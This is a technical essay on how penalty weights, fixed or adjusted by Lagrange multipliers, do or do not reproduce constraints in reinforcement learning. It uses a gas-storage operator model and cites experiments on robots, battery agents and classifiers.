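So far the operator has controlled its stock perfectly. Real operators can't, because weather and supply change the stock between the last purchase and the inspection. Suppose instead that the operator chooses a planned stock, and that the inspected stock is normally distributed around the plan with a standard deviation of 0.05, a little more than one month's typical supply shock in GASRL. The cost in profit depends on the planned stock.

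If the operator planned for exactly 2.49, it would miss the requirement in half of all years, so it plans for more. The difference between the plan and the requirement is its safety margin. Under a fixed charge, the operator widens the margin until a little more gas costs as much as it saves in expected penalties.

With a charge of 10, the best plan is about 2.55. The operator misses the target in one year out of ten and gives up 6.3 in profit. With a charge of 1000, the best plan is about 2.65, or 88% of capacity. The operator misses about once in 1,500 years and gives up 10.2, more than twice the 4.2 that exact compliance would cost. A hundredfold increase in the charge makes the margin only two and a half times as wide, because the probability of a shock falls quickly with its size. But the extra margin is where gas is most expensive to hold. At 2.65, each further hundredth of a unit costs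 about 0.45.

Uncertainty also raises the charge needed to get any compliance. Without it, a charge just above 4.2 was enough. With it, the operator must pay for a margin and will still incur the charge in some years, so it ignores the rule until the charge reaches about 6.9. At that point its plan jumps from 2.20 to 2.54, and it misses the target about one year in six.

When shocks are possible, a proportional penalty no longer enforces the rule exactly. At a weight of 29, which enforced the rule perfectly before, the operator now plans for 2.44 and misses in five years out of six. Adding a little more gas reduces the penalty only in years when the stock would have fallen short, so the operator stops where the chance of a miss equals the marginal cost divided by the weight. To reduce misses to one year in ten, the designer needs a weight of about 354, twelve times the old threshold. At a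 weight of 1000, the operator plans for 2.58 and misses in one year out of 26. Averaging over the possible shocks smooths out the kink in the penalty, and if the shocks are normally distributed, no plan removes the risk of a miss entirely.

A designer can restore the kink by applying it after averaging. Let the rule permit a miss in one year out of ten, and let the penalty be w times the amount by which the operator's chance of missing exceeds 10%. In the small model, every weight above about 10.1 then produces the same plan of 2.55. Even a weight of 1000 doesn't push the operator to 2.65, because the penalty is already zero once the chance of missing falls to 10%. Zhang and colleagues' penalty works this way, with collisions in place of missed targets. This kind of penalty requires an estimate of how often the current policy misses, so a designer can't write it as a deduction in each November's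 reward, as GASRL does. The designer also has to say openly how many misses are acceptable, which a government may be reluctant to do.

If the agent stands in for a real company, an oversized charge distorts the prediction. A simulation with a charge of 1000, when the company faces 10, would overstate the loss of profit by about 60% and national storage by three percentage points of capacity. A reader might then blame the storage rule for a cost that comes from the modeller's choice of weight. If the agent runs a real store, the owner may want a wide margin, but it still reduces profit.

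In the small model, the operator alone pays that price. In a real market, an operator that fills to 88% buys more gas in summer, which tends to raise the price for other buyers. The EU's 2022 law also lets governments compensate storage companies, which shifts part of the cost to whoever funds the compensation. In return, gas users are better protected against a cold winter. They may well value that protection, but a regulator that wanted 88% could have set that target. When a severe penalty on an 83% target produces the same stock, nobody has decided that the extra five points are worth their cost.

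Better information reduces the lost profit without weakening the rule. If the standard deviation falls from 0.05 to 0.025, the best plan under a charge of 1000 drops to 2.58 and the lost profit falls from 10.2 to 7.1. The two-month window in the 2025 EU law should help in a similar way, because an operator that finds it is slightly short on 1 October still has time to buy more.

Experiments with learning agents show the same pattern, though they don't always show whether an agent is cautious or poorly trained. Kang, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Planning of Hybrid Energy Storage Systems using Curtailed Renewable Energy*, trained an agent to store surplus Californian wind and solar power in a battery or turn it into hydrogen. The penalty was proportional to how much the agent tried to overcharge or over-discharge the battery. Beyond a certain weight, the agent concentrated on avoiding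 the penalty and its profit fell. The weight mattered more for agents that received no forecast of the coming surplus, as one would expect if the agents were giving up profit to keep a margin against uncertainty.

*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) compares many methods on simulated robots under a cost limit of 25. It reports that penalty methods need careful tuning and otherwise produce agents that are overcautious or persistently violate the limit. On a four-legged walking task, a penalty method called EPO had a cost of only 13.9 and earned 15% less reward than the paper's own method, which had a cost of 24.5. On a humanoid task, another penalty method, IPO, exceeded the limit, at 30.4. On a hopping task, however, the paper's own method had a cost of just 7.1 and still earned more than every other method that complied, so unused allowance does not prove that reward was lost.

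The learning algorithm can also add a safety margin. Soft Actor-Critic, which trained GASRL's operators, gives the agent a bonus for varying its actions, scaled by a setting called the temperature. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) examines the bonus's effect near a limit. Many actions there lead to failure, so a safe agent has fewer to choose from and collects a smaller bonus. It therefore keeps its distance, even when this lowers its ordinary reward. In a grid world with a cliff, higher temperatures moved the agent's most likely path further from the edge and made it longer.

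Such an agent gives every action at least a small probability, including unsafe ones, so no finite penalty makes it match the constrained solution exactly. Massiani and colleagues prove that a finite penalty is enough if the agent always takes its most likely action. Their proof covers systems with no random shocks and a finite number of states, and GASRL is not such a system. Still, the proof is a reason to suspect that the training method causes some of the regulated operator's caution. Balaconi and colleagues do not report that operator's November stock, so the size of its margin is unknown.

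### Several penalties at once

A weight that is high enough can become too low when the designer adds another penalty. In GASRL, storing more gas means raising the price, and the reward also penalizes price changes. In the small model without uncertainty, suppose these price changes add 50(I − 2.20)² to the operator's cost of reaching a stock of I. The marginal cost at the target doubles to 58, and the cost of full compliance rises to 8.4. A proportional weight of 40, which used to be more than enough, now gives a stock of only 2.40. A fixed charge of 5, which used to produce full compliance, now has no effect.

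One penalty can also make it less costly to comply with another. Suppose the operator has the original cost but also faces a penalty for leaving customers without gas, and each additional unit in storage reduces its expected deductions by 10. The operator now prefers 2.30 even before any storage rule applies. The marginal cost at the target falls from 29 to 19, and the cost of moving to the target falls from 4.2 to 1.8.

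The cost of a rule therefore depends on what else is in the reward. The operator's profit at 2.49 is the same with or without the shortage penalty, but the storage rule appears less than half as expensive when the shortage penalty is already in the reward. GASRL's baseline operator already has a penalty weight of 1000 on market failures, so it probably holds more gas than an operator rewarded only for profit. The difference between the baseline and regulated operators therefore measures what the storage rule adds to an existing incentive.

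Training shows that the baseline operator's goals compete even without the storage rule. Market failures stopped declining after about 32,000 training steps, while the operator's bank balance kept rising unevenly for much longer. Balaconi and colleagues attribute this to periods in which the operator gave up profit for steadier prices.

Zhang and colleagues simulated an agent that had to reach a goal while staying within separate limits on contact with hazards and pillars. When they penalized only one kind of contact, the agent respected that limit and broke the other. With both penalties, it respected both limits but earned less reward than with either penalty alone. Weights therefore have to be chosen together, as Ramirez and colleagues argue, and a designer who adds a penalty has to recheck the existing weights.

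Two requirements can be too close together for an operator to meet both reliably. GASRL penalizes a missed storage target and an overflowing store, and the two limits are 0.51 units apart. With a standard deviation of 0.05, an operator can stay clear of both. If the standard deviation is 0.15 and each violation carries a penalty of 1000 on the same day, the best plan is close to the midpoint, at about 2.74, and the operator still breaks one of the limits in about one year out of eleven. Raising both penalties to a million wouldn't make violations noticeably rarer, because moving away from one limit means moving towards the other. To reduce violations, the operator would need a larger store, a lower target or better control over its stock.

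## When no fixed weight reproduces the rule

In the small model without shocks, a high enough weight on a proportional penalty or a fixed charge made the operator hold exactly the stock that the rule required. No such weight exists for some other rules. Whether one exists depends on what the penalty measures and on whether the rule tolerates any violations.

### The constrained problem and its weighted version

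Researchers usually describe a reinforcement learning task as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, rewards and the probability of reaching each next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, which is why GASRL's state has to include averages of past prices. A constrained Markov decision process adds one or more quantities, such as missed targets, each with a limit. The task is then to find the policy with the highest expected total reward among those that keep the expected total of each added quantity within its limit.

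Let J(π) be what policy π is expected to earn in the agent's own objective, V(π) its expected total of violations, and d the limit. The constrained problem is

maximise J(π) subject to V(π) ≤ d

and its Lagrangian combines both parts into one number:

L(π, w) = J(π) − w(V(π) − d).

If the designer fixes the weight w, then wd is the same for every policy and doesn't affect which policy is best. The agent therefore maximises J(π) − wV(π), losing w for every unit of violation. Because this objective doesn't include the limit d, the agent has no way to learn whether the rule allows one miss per run or five. The designer can only look for a weight at which the agent's violation happens to equal d.

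### A limit that no weight can hit

Ramirez and colleagues use a problem with a single variable to prove that sometimes no fixed weight reproduces the rule. The task is to minimize cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below a limit ε. For illustration, x could be how hard a factory runs, with cos x as its losses and sin x as its emissions. Running harder cuts losses from 1 to 0 and raises emissions from 0 to 1, so the best choice is to run up to the emissions limit, at x = arcsin ε. With a limit of 0.5, x is about 0.52 and losses are about 0.87.

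If a penalty replaces the limit, the factory minimises cos x + c sin x, where c is the weight on emissions. This total is 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2. Its graph arches upward between these points, so the lowest total is always at one of the ends. If c is below 1, the factory runs at full capacity and emits 1, as if there were no limit. If c is above 1, it shuts down, with zero emissions but maximum losses. At c = 1 the two ends tie, so no weight produces x = arcsin ε.

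Setting the weight to the marginal cost at the constrained solution worked in the small storage model, but it fails here. For a limit of 0.5, that weight is 0.58, and the weighted total is 1 at x = 0, 0.58 at x = π/2 and 1.15 at the constrained solution. The constrained solution has the highest total of any x, which makes it the worst choice at this weight.

A graph of losses against emissions shows why no fixed weight reproduces the rule. The possible combinations form a quarter circle from (1, 0) to (0, 1) that bulges away from the origin. Combinations with the same weighted total lie on a straight line, and the weight sets its slope. The total is smallest where this line, moved towards the origin at the same slope, last touches the curve. Because the curve bulges outward, that point is always one of its ends. If the curve sagged towards the origin instead, the point could be anywhere along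 it, and changing the weight would move it.

The curve sags when each further bit of compliance costs more than the one before, as in the small model, and bulges when it costs less. A storage operator that had to open a second site to comply might face a bulge, because most of the cost would come with the first extra unit of gas. Ramirez and colleagues point out that a designer can't check for a bulge near the limit without knowing the trade-off there, which amounts to having already solved the constrained problem.

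### Penalties that apply only to violations

This proof concerns a penalty on the constrained quantity itself, so the factory is penalized for emissions below the limit as well as above it. GASRL's storage penalty applies only to violations, and Ramirez and colleagues exempt penalties of that form from their criticism.

Suppose the exemption applies in the cosine example, so that the factory pays c only for emissions above 0.5 and gains nothing by running below the limit. Its total is 0.87 at the limit and 0.5c at full output, so every weight above 1.73, three times the marginal cost at the solution, gives exactly the right answer. The bulge raises the weight needed, but a finite weight still works.

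Some of the objections that Ramirez and colleagues raise also apply to GASRL's form. One is that a weight is meaningful only within its own model. GASRL uses a weight of 1000 in a market where filling the whole store costs about 3. A model with prices in euros would need a different weight but could keep the same 83% target. Another objection concerns accountability, since lowering a weight can relax a requirement while looking like routine tuning. This is less of a problem for GASRL because its formula includes the required level, so anyone with the regulated operator's November stocks could check them against it. However, Balaconi and colleagues do not report those stocks.

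The exemption also depends on how the rule treats occasional misses. If the rule is "at least 2.49 every November", GASRL's penalty applies only to violations. But if the rule is "no more than one miss in ten years", the constrained quantity is the number of misses, and the penalty applies to every miss, including those the rule allows. GASRL is then penalizing the constrained quantity itself, so the exemption no longer covers it.

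### When the best policy has to randomise

In the small model without shocks, full compliance costs 4.2 a year. Under a rule that allows misses in 10% of years, the operator does best to hold 2.20 in one year out of ten, perhaps chosen at random, and 2.49 in the others. This lowers its average cost to 3.8. No fixed charge for a miss reliably produces this policy. The operator misses every year if the charge is below 4.2 and never misses if it is above. At exactly 4.2, every miss rate is equally good.

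In the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári (2020) works through a similar case with two states, left and right. An agent on the left can stay, which scores nothing, or move right, which adds 1 to its own objective but subtracts 1 from a second score. An agent already on the right stays there and earns 1 on both. The rule is that the second score must not be negative on average. For simplicity, only the first step counts.

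Suppose the agent starts on the left 80% of the time. If it always moves right, it averages 1 on its own objective but −0.6 on the second score, which breaks the rule. If it always stays, it averages 0.2 on both. The best permitted policy is to move right a quarter of the time, which brings the second score to zero and the agent's own objective to 0.4, twice what it gets by always staying.

With a weight w on the second score, moving right from the left state is worth 1 − w and staying is worth 0. The agent always moves if w is below 1 and always stays if w is above 1. At the correct weight, 1, the two actions are worth the same, so every policy earns the same weighted total. Szepesvári compares this with rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays all three moves at random, every strategy does equally well on average, so knowing the opponent's strategy doesn't help a player choose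 a move.

The difficulty is general, because an ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that doesn't randomise. A policy that mixes two actions can be optimal only if both are equally good, and then any other mix is optimal too. So when the right policy is a mix, a fixed weight can make it optimal but not uniquely optimal. *Safe Value Functions*, by Massiani and colleagues, reaches the same conclusion. A large enough penalty enforces a rule that tolerates no risk, but if the rule allows some risk, there may be no penalty for which every optimal policy both stays within the limit and earns the most that the limit allows.

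Randomised policies are hard to defend in public. Szepesvári mentions accountability and reproducibility, and a storage company could hardly tell a ministry that it had skipped the target because of a random choice. However, in a problem with finitely many states and n limits, some optimal policy randomises in at most n states, so the amount of randomness can be small. Ruling out randomness altogether makes the problem harder to solve, because deciding whether any non-random policy meets the limits is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast on all large cases.

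Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, argue that such problems are not contrived. In their example, an agent has to watch two regions for at least a third of the time each and otherwise spend as much time as possible at a base between them. From the base it can go to either region, and from a region it can stay or return. The agent can achieve this by choosing its move with a fair coin toss at every step, which leads it to spend a third of its time in each place.

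Suppose the designer gives the agent a reward of 1 for each step at the base and sets a separate weight for each of the two regions. If both weights are below 1, the agent returns to the base at every opportunity and spends half its time there, which leaves too little time to spend a third in each region. If either weight is above 1, the agent settles in the region with the higher weight and never leaves. If both are 1, every policy earns the same reward. The Lagrangian then equals one third, which is the largest share of time the agent can spend at the base under the rule, so the weighted problem gives the right value but doesn't identify a policy that achieves it.

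The agent could also do without a coin if it remembered where it had been. It could repeat a cycle of two steps in the first region, one at the base, two in the second region and one at the base, which would give each place a third of the time. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues provide such a memory by letting the agent observe weights that rise as it falls behind on a requirement. Their method is related to the algorithms that adjust multipliers during training.

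Random shocks can replace some of the mixing between plans. When the small model's inspected stock varies by 0.05 around the plan, a fixed charge of about 10 reproduces a 10% allowance, because the operator then plans for 2.55 and misses the target one year in ten. No fixed charge reproduces an allowance of one year in four, because the operator ignores the target every year when the charge is below about 6.9 and misses it no more than about one year in six when the charge is higher. The best policy under the one-in-four allowance is to plan for 2.54 in nine years out of ten and ignore the target in the tenth, at an average cost of 5.2. A steady plan of about 2.52 costs almost the same and needs no randomizing, but no fixed charge makes the operator choose it.

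The reverse mismatch can also occur, when the rule limits the worst case but the penalty applies to an average. *The Weakest Link* (Zimmer, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studies small language models that learn to reason from larger ones. Under a penalty on average disagreement with the larger model, long stretches of safe text can offset a serious logical error by the small one. The paper proves that no constant weight on this kind of cost reproduces a worst-case limit in every problem. For storage, a limit of 0.05 on the average yearly shortfall would allow an operator to enter one winter in thirty with a stock of 0.99, barely a third of capacity, if it complied in all the others. The EU rule lets a full site offset an emptier one in the same country, but it doesn't allow offsetting between years.

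### Rare violations

A penalty can also fail because the agent rarely incurs it. Suppose a forbidden act gives the agent a reward of 10 and leads to a penalised event 1% of the time. The expected penalty is a hundredth of the full amount, so the penalty must exceed 1000 to make the act a net loss.

GASRL's penalty for market failures is close to this figure. A failure reduces the reward by at least 1000, so the operator will accept an additional 1% risk of running out of gas if it gains much more than 10 in return. It is unlikely to gain that much on the gas itself, but it could by avoiding deductions for large price swings.

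What matters is how far the act changes the probability. If the event happens 2% of the time anyway and 3% of the time after the act, the threshold is still 1000. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, turn this into a general formula for tasks that end in either a safe or an unsafe state. They prove that the best policy has the lowest possible chance of ending unsafely if the penalty for doing so is larger than

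(highest reward per step − lowest reward per step) × D / C.

Here D is the largest expected number of steps before the task ends. C measures controllability, roughly the smallest difference that a change of policy makes to the chance of ending safely. With rewards that vary by 1 per step, a D of 10 and a C of 0.01, the threshold is again 1000. As C approaches zero, the threshold grows without limit.

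Rare penalties are also hard to learn from. An agent that tries the forbidden act 100 times has a 37% chance of never seeing the event. With a penalty of 1100, the act loses 1 on average, but the results vary so much that the agent needs about 48,000 tries before the average loss is twice its standard error. With a penalty of 2000 it needs about 1,600 tries, and no penalty, however large, brings the number below about 400. But Nangue Tasse and colleagues found that larger penalties slowed training in a small grid world where chance overrode a quarter of the agent's moves.

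If the designer can observe the forbidden act, penalising it directly is much easier. Any penalty above 10 is then enough, and the agent receives it every time it commits the act.

### When a large enough penalty does work

Defenders of penalty terms can reply that many rules tolerate no violations, and that for these a designer only needs a large enough penalty. Suppose at least one policy complies with certainty. Let G be the most that any violating policy earns above the best compliant one, and let δ be the smallest chance of a violation among the violating policies. A penalty greater than G/δ makes every violating policy worse than the best compliant one. If the numbers of states and actions are finite, δ is above zero, because only finitely many non-random policies need checking.

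With continuous choices, such as a price, some policies may violate the rule with a probability arbitrarily close to zero. A finite penalty then works only if the gain from violating shrinks at least as fast as that probability. Massiani and colleagues avoid this problem for systems with predictable outcomes, but their proof also requires bounded rewards and an agent that starts where compliance is still possible.

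Zimmer and colleagues instead let the penalty grow without bound. In their method, an agent that violates the constraint receives the penalty in place of its reward at every later step. They prove that a policy complies with probability one if it remains optimal, with a finite value, as the penalty tends to infinity. This condition excludes problems in which every policy has some chance of a violation, because every policy's expected penalty then grows without bound.

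Strictly speaking, GASRL is such a problem. Its shocks follow a normal distribution, which has no upper bound, so no operator can be certain of meeting the target. But if an operator can steer its November stock to the midpoint between the target and a full store, only a shock of about six standard deviations in the final month would push it below the target. Such a shock is unlikely to occur even once in the 125,000 simulated years of training. A large penalty is therefore close enough in GASRL for a rule that tolerates no misses. If the rule allowed one miss in ten years, the same penalty would make the operator give up profit to avoid permitted misses.

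### Can one reward express any goal?

These results bear on the reward hypothesis in reinforcement learning, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed in 2004. The hypothesis is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single reward. If the hypothesis is right, a regulator's requirement can be expressed in a reward, and a designer who fails to express it has chosen the wrong reward.

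Nangue Tasse and colleagues argue that separate costs and limits give the designer more to specify, and that a better reward function achieves the same end. Szepesvári concludes that constrained problems are different from single-reward problems and that the reward hypothesis is too narrow to cover them. But he sees a use for single-reward methods inside algorithms that keep readjusting the weights.

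In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) give the exact conditions a goal must meet for a single reward to express it. Four of the five are the standard axioms of rational choice under risk. The fifth is, roughly, that adding the same first step to two possible futures may scale the preference between them but not reverse it. Constrained problems can violate two of the standard axioms, independence and continuity.

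Independence requires that if A is better than B, then a gamble between A and some third outcome C is better than the same gamble with B in place of A. The following counterexample adapts one from Bowling and colleagues to storage. Suppose that a miss earns the operator 1, compliance earns 0, and the rule allows misses in half of all years. Plan A misses half the time and plan B always misses, so only A is permitted. Now suppose a fair coin decides each year whether the operator follows its plan or has to comply. Plan A then leads to misses in a quarter of years and earns 0.25. Plan B leads to misses in half of them, which the rule permits, and earns 0.5, so B is now the better plan.

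Someone who accepts the axioms can argue that the rule is at fault. A limit on an average lets good luck in one situation offset violations in another. In Szepesvári's example, the agent is allowed to move right from the left state only because it sometimes starts on the right. If it always started on the left, it would have to stay there every time. A regulator may find that hard to justify. But regulators do set limits on how often something may happen, and an agent that has to respect such a limit needs a method that can represent it.

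A rule that applies to every November avoids the problem with averages, but it can conflict with continuity if the regulator means it absolutely. Continuity requires that for any good, middling and bad outcome, some gamble between the good and the bad is as attractive as the middling one. Someone who holds that no profit justifies any additional risk of a violation rejects every such gamble. An operator facing a finite penalty always accepts some of them. With a penalty of 1000, the operator takes a 1% risk of a violation for any gain above 10, and a 0.01% risk for any gain above 0.1.

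## Setting the weight, adjusting it in training, or building the limit in

A designer can choose the penalty weight by hand, let training adjust it, or restrict the agent's actions so that it cannot break the rule. A fixed weight is the simplest to program, but finding a good one can take many training runs.

### Searching for a fixed weight

A weight converts units of violation into units of reward, so choosing one starts with the size of the other reward terms. In GASRL, deductions for price swings average about 18 a year. A penalty of 0.1 for a missed target would be negligible beside them, while a penalty of 1000 is larger than fifty years of them combined. The designer can make weights easier to read by dividing the agent's own objective by its typical yearly variation and the shortfall by the required stock. Under a proportional penalty, a weight of 1 then means that an empty store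 lowers the reward by about as much as an ordinary year's variation in the agent's own objective.

The next step is to train an agent with no penalty for the rule and measure how far it falls short of the rule. If it complies anyway, the rule may need no penalty term. The training has to run to the end, because GASRL's baseline operator reached the 83% target early and then settled ten percentage points below it.

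Two more runs with low proportional weights give a rough marginal cost of compliance. In the small model, the operator holds 2.30 units of gas at a weight of 10 and 2.40 at a weight of 20. It stops adding gas when the next unit would cost as much as the weight, so the marginal cost is 10 at a stock of 2.30 and 20 at 2.40. Extending a straight line through these two points to the target of 2.49 gives 29, which is correct. In a full simulation, marginal cost may not follow a straight line, and shocks raise the necessary weight. Once the stock in the small model became uncertain, it took a weight of 354 to reduce misses to one year in ten. The search should therefore start at the estimate and mostly go upwards.

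*Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (Moghimi and Ávila Pires, 2026) offers a more direct way to measure this cost. Its agent receives the limit as an input, so the same trained agent can run under a strict or loose limit. The paper plots the agent's reward against the limit on a task in which a simulated car has to reach goals while avoiding unsafe areas. The slope of that curve shows how much reward the agent gains from a slightly looser limit, which is the marginal cost of compliance. A storage operator trained this way could show what targets of 80%, 83% and 90% would each cost, without separate training for each. The designer only has to know a sensible range of limits in advance.

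From the starting estimate, the designer tries weights that grow by a roughly constant factor, such as 30, 100, 300 and 1000. Once one weight is too low and the next too high, the designer can try one between them and keep narrowing the interval. Ramirez and colleagues did this for a small image-recognition network that had to switch off at least half of its connections. A weight of 0.001 left 84.5% of them active, and a weight of 1 left 25.3%. After five more runs, a weight of about 0.22 left 50.5% active, which was within their tolerance of one percentage point. Under a strict limit of 50%, they would have had to keep the network from the run before, which left 46.9% active at a weight of about 0.27.

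Training involves randomness, so each weight needs several runs. For one method on a hopping-robot task, Belouadah and colleagues report an average reward of 607 over five runs, with a margin of error of 475. A single run could have made that method look useless or fairly good. Testing six weights with five runs each would take thirty training runs, or 3.75 million simulated years for GASRL.

The designer should report violations and the agent's own objective separately, because the total reward changes with the weight. In the small model, an operator facing a proportional weight of 20 loses 2.0 in profit and 1.8 in penalties, or 3.8 in total. At a weight of 29, it loses 4.2 in profit and incurs no penalty. Comparing totals would favour the weight of 20, at which the operator misses the target every year. Salaorni and colleagues avoid this mistake by leaving out the training penalty when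 they compare their battery agent with other strategies.

The test also has to cover enough years. An operator that misses one November in a hundred still has a 5% chance of complying in 300 Novembers in a row. Ten thirty-year runs without a miss are therefore only just enough to rule out a 1% miss rate. GASRL needs more than that, because its demand shocks last for years and misses are likely to cluster.

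### How narrow the useful range can be

Older experiments show how easily a search for the right weight can fail. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, simulated a four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower zone. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot collected its reward and ignored the limit. With a weight of 5, it stayed within the limit but never learned to earn any reward. The only other weight they tried was 50. A workable value may lie between 1 and 5, but a designer who went up in powers of ten would have missed it.

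A weight that works for one agent may also fail for another. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, limited the average torque that six simulated robots could apply to their joints to 25%. The table gives each robot's torque, with its reward in brackets. The last column gives the results when a multiplier adjusts the weight during training.

| Robot | No penalty | Weight 0.1 | Weight 100 | Multiplier |
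|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4% (94) | 32.8% (17) | 2.4% (12) | 24.0% (73) |
| Walker | 24.6% (3364) | 13.6% (824) | 17.8% (266) | 25.2% (592) |
| Hopper | 31.5% (2611) | 15.7% (866) | 14.3% (329) | 26.0% (1139) |
| Humanoid | 28.6% (617) | 28.5% (1152) | 30.5% (119) | 24.3% (606) |
| Half-cheetah | 37.8% (2990) | 13.9% (−0.4) | 13.9% (−2.4) | 26.7% (1547) |
| Ant | 36.7% (1313) | 16.6% (1012) | 16.7% (957) | 15.2% (1032) |

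A weight of 0.1 kept four of the six robots within the limit, but one of them, the half-cheetah, earned no reward. Raising the weight to 100 made the humanoid use more torque, perhaps because its training failed. Splitting an interval to find the right weight works only if a higher weight reliably reduces violations, which it did not do here.

Each new requirement multiplies the number of weight combinations to search. In their 2022 work on agents for video games, Roy and colleagues tried seven values for each weight, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward. When the agent only had to keep looking at a marker, all seven weights produced compliance and several also produced good performance. Adding the requirement to stay out of lava meant training 49 agents, of which two complied and did the main task well. With a third requirement, not to run out of energy, none of the 343 agents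 both complied and did the main task well. GASRL's reward has three weights, so a grid with seven values of each would also take 343 runs. A grid is a crude way to search, and Roy and colleagues accept that expert knowledge or another strategy would help.

Some weights matter much less. Salaorni and colleagues tried eight values, from 0 to 2, for the penalty on impossible battery requests. The best was 0.1, but even values far from it gave better average results than most of the simple rules they tested. Their system corrects impossible requests anyway, so the weight affects only how well the agent learns.

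### Letting training adjust the weight

A multiplier starts at some value, usually zero, and changes after each batch of simulated experience:

w ← max(0, w + η(V − d))

Here V is the measured violation, d is the limit and η is the step size. The weight rises while violations exceed the limit and falls while they are below it, but never below zero. Ramirez and colleagues point out that a fixed weight is the special case in which η is zero. The designer still has to choose η, but it mainly determines how quickly and smoothly the weight reaches its final value, whereas the choice of a fixed weight determines the agent's final behaviour.

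In the small model, let V − d be the required stock minus the actual stock, 2.49 − I, which is negative when the operator holds more than required. If the operator finds its best stock, 2.20 + w/100, before each update, a step size of 50 raises the weight from 0 to 14.5, 21.8 and 25.4, approaching 29. The stock rises from 2.20 to 2.35, 2.42 and 2.45, approaching 2.49. The designer doesn't need to know the marginal cost, because the weight converges to it. This measure gives a bonus for surplus gas, which made a fixed weight very sensitive to error, but here the updates correct the error.

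The choice of measure affects whether the multiplier can fall. GASRL's shortfall is never negative, so with a limit of zero, a multiplier on it would rise after every miss and never fall. Moghimi and Ávila Pires limit the amount by which costs exceed a budget, and they subtract a small tolerance in the update so that the multiplier can fall when the excess is close to zero.

Using the stock itself avoids that problem but causes another when the stock is uncertain. The multiplier settles at the value that gives an average stock of 2.49, so if shocks are symmetrical, the operator misses the target in half of all years. Moghimi and Ávila Pires found a similar weakness on the car task. An agent with a limit on its average cost stayed slightly below that limit on average but often exceeded it in individual runs, sometimes by more than a factor of two. When they limited the excess instead, the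 expected excess was almost zero and the agent gave up relatively little reward.

For a rule that allows one miss in ten years, the designer can limit the share of Novembers missed to 0.1. In the small model with shocks, the penalty for a miss then settles at about 10, the value that produces the allowed miss rate.

If the rule allows one miss in four years, the charge never settles. Below about 6.9, the operator ignores the target, so the charge rises. Above 6.9, it misses only about one year in six, so the charge falls. The operator ignores the target for around a tenth of its training, which brings its miss rate over the whole of training to the permitted one in four. But the agent that the designer saves at the end either ignores the target every year or complies more often than the rule requires. To reproduce the permitted rate, the designer would have to save both kinds of agent and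 choose between them at random.

### Two speeds of learning

These calculations assume that the operator adapts fully before each update. In practice, training changes the policy and the multiplier together, so the multiplier has to change much more slowly than the policy. In Tessler and colleagues' method, the agent acts and the program subtracts the current multiplier times the violation from its reward. The program then updates the multiplier, the policy and the network that estimates future reward, with the multiplier changing slowest and the network fastest.

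Tessler and colleagues prove that this process converges to a policy that meets the limit. The proof requires the multiplier's step size to shrink towards zero relative to the policy's. It also assumes that some small change would improve any policy that breaks the limit, so training cannot get stuck at one. The theorem guarantees compliance, but not the highest reward that a compliant agent could earn.

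In the table, no robot trained with a multiplier exceeded the 25% limit by more than two percentage points, although three exceeded it slightly. On the walker, however, the agent with no penalty used 24.6% torque and earned nearly six times as much reward as the agent with a multiplier. A designer who first trained the walker without a penalty would have seen that it already met the limit and didn't need one.

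For a yearly storage target, the multiplier has to change very slowly. Each time the weight changes, the operator has to relearn its spring and summer prices, and a November penalty takes many simulated years to affect its spring decisions. If the weight doubles during that time, the increase is based on the behavior of an operator that has not yet adjusted to the previous one.

Roy and colleagues combined multipliers with Soft Actor-Critic. GASRL used the same algorithm to train its operators, so a designer could add multipliers for gas storage too. Soft Actor-Critic reuses stored experience, and a stored reward that includes the penalty would be out of date once the multiplier changed. Roy and colleagues avoid this by training a separate estimate of future violations for each requirement.

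Ramirez and colleagues tested whether a step size is easier to choose than a weight. Their program had to sort 400 points, split evenly between two classes, while giving one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 values, zero and 19 from 0.0001 to 100, both as fixed weights and as step sizes for a multiplier. No fixed weight came within a percentage point of the target. The 14 lowest left the average at about 54% or less, and the other six pushed it to about 75% or more. With a multiplier, 15 of the 20 step sizes hit the target, and the other five were too small for the weight to grow in time. Accuracy was 84% with the multiplier, compared with 74% for the fixed weight that came closest to the target.

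This is good evidence that multipliers are easier to tune, but it doesn't show that a fixed weight would have failed. The fixed weights tested jump from 1 to 2.15, and Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search may well find a suitable one in between. A designer would look between 1.83 and 1.86, where all the successful multipliers ended. Five of those runs finished just short of 70%, the lowest at 69.93%, so a strict threshold would need a slightly higher target. The multipliers added only about 5% to the computing time per run on this task and less than 2% on the image-recognition network.

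### Oscillation, damping and rules that cannot be met

A multiplier responds to violations that have already happened, so it can overshoot. In the small model, a step size of 200 raises the weight from 0 to 58, and the operator then holds 2.78 units. That is 0.29 more than required, so the next update returns the weight to 0 and the cycle repeats. With any smaller step size, the weight eventually settles at 29.

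Achiam and colleagues observed such a delay in their four-legged robot. With a multiplier, the robot roughly respected the limit until about the 350th round of training, when it learned to run. Violations then rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. On a simpler robot, a starting multiplier of 1000 ensured compliance but could greatly reduce the reward. They argue that a high starting value is not a general solution, because the multiplier may have fallen by the time the agent discovers how to earn more reward by breaking the rule.

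The usual remedy is damping, which adds a second part to the weight, proportional to the current violation. This part reacts immediately and shrinks with the violation, so the slower, accumulated part is less likely to overshoot. On the cosine problem, where no fixed weight works, Ramirez and colleagues found that an undamped multiplier failed to converge, while a strongly damped one reached the right answer at every limit they tested.

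The 2026 comparison by Belouadah and colleagues shows that damping does not help on every task. A plain multiplier and a damped one each kept the average cost within the limit of 25 on five of nine simulated robot tasks. Both complied on a hopping task and on a task that involved finding buttons. The damped version earned a reward of 1579 on the hopping task, compared with 607 for the plain one, but 1.4 on the button task, compared with 9.1.

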